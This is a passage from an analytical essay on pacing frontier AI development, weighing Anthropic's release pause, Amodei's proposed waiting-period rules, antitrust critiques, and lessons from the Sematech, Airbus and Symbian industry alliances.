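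The measures in force are not yet a restraint pact. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A company can release models quickly while slowing the research behind them, but nobody outside Google can confirm that it has slowed its research.

The evaluators were supposed to help with this problem. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomed their arrival but thought they had received less access than promised because the companies were protecting their intellectual property. Limited access weakens any future pact that depends, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, on companies seeing each other's progress soon enough, because a company would use its trade secrets to get ahead unseen.

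### How the measures would affect a lead

Anthropic's delay could set it back significantly relative to its competitors. At Epoch AI's recent trend of 14 points a year, six weeks of progress amount to about 1.6 points, and only two points separated the best OpenAI and Anthropic models in September. The actual setback is probably smaller because Anthropic is still doing small-scale research and can keep improving its existing models.

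Anthropic has also paused new frontier releases until it can better detect misuse, according to Freedom Bunker. Although slower training helps followers catch up, slower release makes it harder, because Anthropic can still use an unreleased model for its own research once the 14 days are over.

The effect of a legal waiting period would depend on who had to wait. Amodei would apply it to frontier models that are much more capable than earlier ones. If the law compared each model with the same company's previous model, every frontier developer would wait at the same stage, and the time between them would stay about the same. If it compared each model with the best in the world, only the leading developer would wait. A 60-day wait could then shorten its lead by up to 60 days with each new model, which is more than the roughly seven weeks that separated the top two developers in September. The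 reduction would probably be smaller, because the leader's existing models would still do some of the work.

The second version would therefore automatically slow the growth of a lead. It would also give the leader a reason to make several small improvements, each below the threshold, or to hide a finished model from the regulator. Both versions leave Chinese developers free to continue unless their government adopts a similar rule. Amodei thought American developers were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the rule delayed each new American model by 60 days and did not delay Chinese models, three generations would eliminate a six-month lead.

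Amodei had a separate reason for wanting Anthropic to lead. He argued that a leading company's safety practices spread because talented people and customers reward them, which forces rivals to adopt them too. He acknowledged that being ahead also makes the whole field move faster. By this argument, Anthropic should give up some of its lead if that makes others more careful, but should not fall so far behind that nobody follows its example. Anthropic would have to judge much of this itself, even though it benefits from leading.

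### Whether pacing protects incumbents

Critics see the proposals as a way for established companies to protect themselves. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only large companies could afford to comply, so the rules would stifle new competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, likewise thought established companies would write the rules and shut others out. He also objected that Amodei had not explained how to control the officials who could stop a company's work.

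In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down. He accepted that commercial competition makes the risks worse but did not want the industry to police itself. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

The antitrust objection is strongest against a private pact. If a few companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, each could spend less on research without losing customers to the others. That would look like an ordinary cartel even if the companies sincerely feared a catastrophe. A law would make such an agreement unnecessary and let people who do not profit from the limits set them, though incumbents would still lobby over the details.

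The claim about new companies is weaker. Amodei's five principles cover only developers at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt until they had nearly caught up. He would also let states impose stricter rules and keep companies liable for harm caused by carelessness. These provisions would cost Anthropic money, so they would be odd choices for a company that wanted only protection.

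Open-weight developers have a better reason to worry, because under Amodei's fifth principle authorities could block a model whose security did not match its capabilities. A developer can't secure weights it has published for anyone to download. A law requiring secure weights above a certain capability level would therefore end open releases above that level, however small or careful the developer. There may be good safety reasons for such a law, but it would still help the leaders, since every trailing company that relied on those releases could fall further behind.

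Others thought Amodei's plan was too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban AI too powerful for people to control. An effective ban would preserve the existing order among developers but prevent any of them from using a lead to build such a system.

### Chips, aircraft and phones

Alliances in older industries provide better evidence because they have had time to succeed or fail. American chipmakers founded Sematech after Japanese companies overtook them in world sales. European manufacturers founded Airbus to compete with Boeing and other American aircraft makers. Phone makers founded Symbian to develop a shared operating system before Microsoft could dominate phones as it had dominated personal computers.

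| | Sematech | Airbus | Symbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1987 | 1970 | 1998 |
| First members | 14 American chipmakers, including Intel and IBM | French and German manufacturers; Spain's CASA joined in 1971 | Nokia, Ericsson, Motorola and Psion |
| Money | About $200 million a year, half from the US government until 1996 | About $18 billion in subsidies by 2006, by the US government's count | The members' own money and licence fees |
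| Result | The American share of chip sales passed Japan's again around 1993 | Delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003 | Ran most smartphones in 2007; Nokia abandoned it in 2011 |
| Time to that result | About 6 years | 33 years | 9 years to dominance, then less than 4 to collapse |

Sematech's members first planned to develop manufacturing methods together, but soon found that the companies with the best methods did not want to share them. The consortium turned instead to its members' equipment suppliers, as Peter Grindley, David Mowery and Brian Silverman described in 1994. Better machines helped all the members without requiring Intel to teach its competitors how it made chips.

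Government money and a visible foreign rival helped keep Sematech together, though three members still left in the early 1990s. In a 1996 study, Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated that Sematech led its members to cut their combined research spending by about $300 million a year, which suggests that they were duplicating less work. But if sharing saved that much, the companies might have funded the consortium without government money.

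It is hard to tell how much of the American recovery was due to Sematech, because Intel had also moved out of memory chips and was earning far more from processors, while Korean companies were taking memory sales from the Japanese. A common rival was not enough to sustain a related project, US Memories, which seven American companies announced in June 1989 as a joint venture to make memory chips. Memory prices then fell, too few computer makers invested, and the project collapsed in January 1990. Its potential customers disliked depending on Japan, but they were unwilling to pay for an alternative once Japanese chips became cheap again.

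Sematech would have been too slow for an AI race. It opened its laboratory about a year after the industry decided to create it, while OpenAI's longest recent lead on Epoch AI's index lasted 103 days. Trailing AI developers might still be able to use Sematech's approach, jointly paying for testing, security or better training software while keeping their best research to themselves, as its members did. But they would gain on the leader only if suppliers withheld the improvements from it. Sematech did not have this problem inside the United States, because the largest American chipmakers were members.

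The partners in Airbus were more closely tied to each other. Governments lent most of the money to develop its early aircraft and expected repayment only if the aircraft sold. The partners also divided the work so that each became expert in different parts of the same aircraft. A country that left would keep a factory for wings or fuselages but have no complete aircraft to sell.

The alliance survived serious setbacks. The British government withdrew in 1969, though the British company Hawker Siddeley stayed on to make the wings. The first Airbus entered service in 1974 and sold poorly for several years. In the late 1970s Boeing tried to recruit British Aerospace to build wings for its new 757. Offers like this break up coalitions in the apex game, but British Aerospace joined Airbus in 1979. It received a fifth of the consortium and a lasting role in building its aircraft, which was probably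 worth more than work as a supplier to Boeing.

AI companies would find such bonds harder to create, because a data centre or researcher that leaves a joint project can be useful to the leader almost immediately, while a factory built for Airbus wings could not easily make anything else. An AI alliance could copy part of the arrangement by training models that ran only across several members' data centres, but departing members could still take the finished weights with them. Airbus also needed more than three decades to overtake Boeing. It had time to correct its mistakes because its governments were patient and a successful aircraft design could sell for thirty years. If one AI developer's lead grew steadily over a few years, its followers would have time to recover from perhaps one failed generation of models.

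Symbian quickly established a shared product, but its members built different interfaces on the same software, so a program written for one company's phone often did not run on another's. Nokia was already the largest phone maker, and its influence grew as its partners left, including Motorola, which sold its stake in 2003. In 2008 Nokia agreed to pay about €264 million for the 52% of Symbian it did not own, then turned the software over to a foundation that would make it free and open.

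By then Apple had released the iPhone, and Google was offering phone makers a better alternative for free. Samsung and Sony Ericsson switched to Google's Android system without having to organise a new alliance or negotiate a share of the proceeds. Android passed Symbian in sales around the end of 2010. No government was paying Symbian's members to stay, and Microsoft, the rival that had brought them together, was no longer the main threat.

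Symbian collapsed less than four years after the iPhone's release, but each company's decision to leave took much less time. An AI developer in a struggling alliance could leave just as easily if the leader sold access to its model at a reasonable price, because it could abandon joint training and rent the better model the same day.
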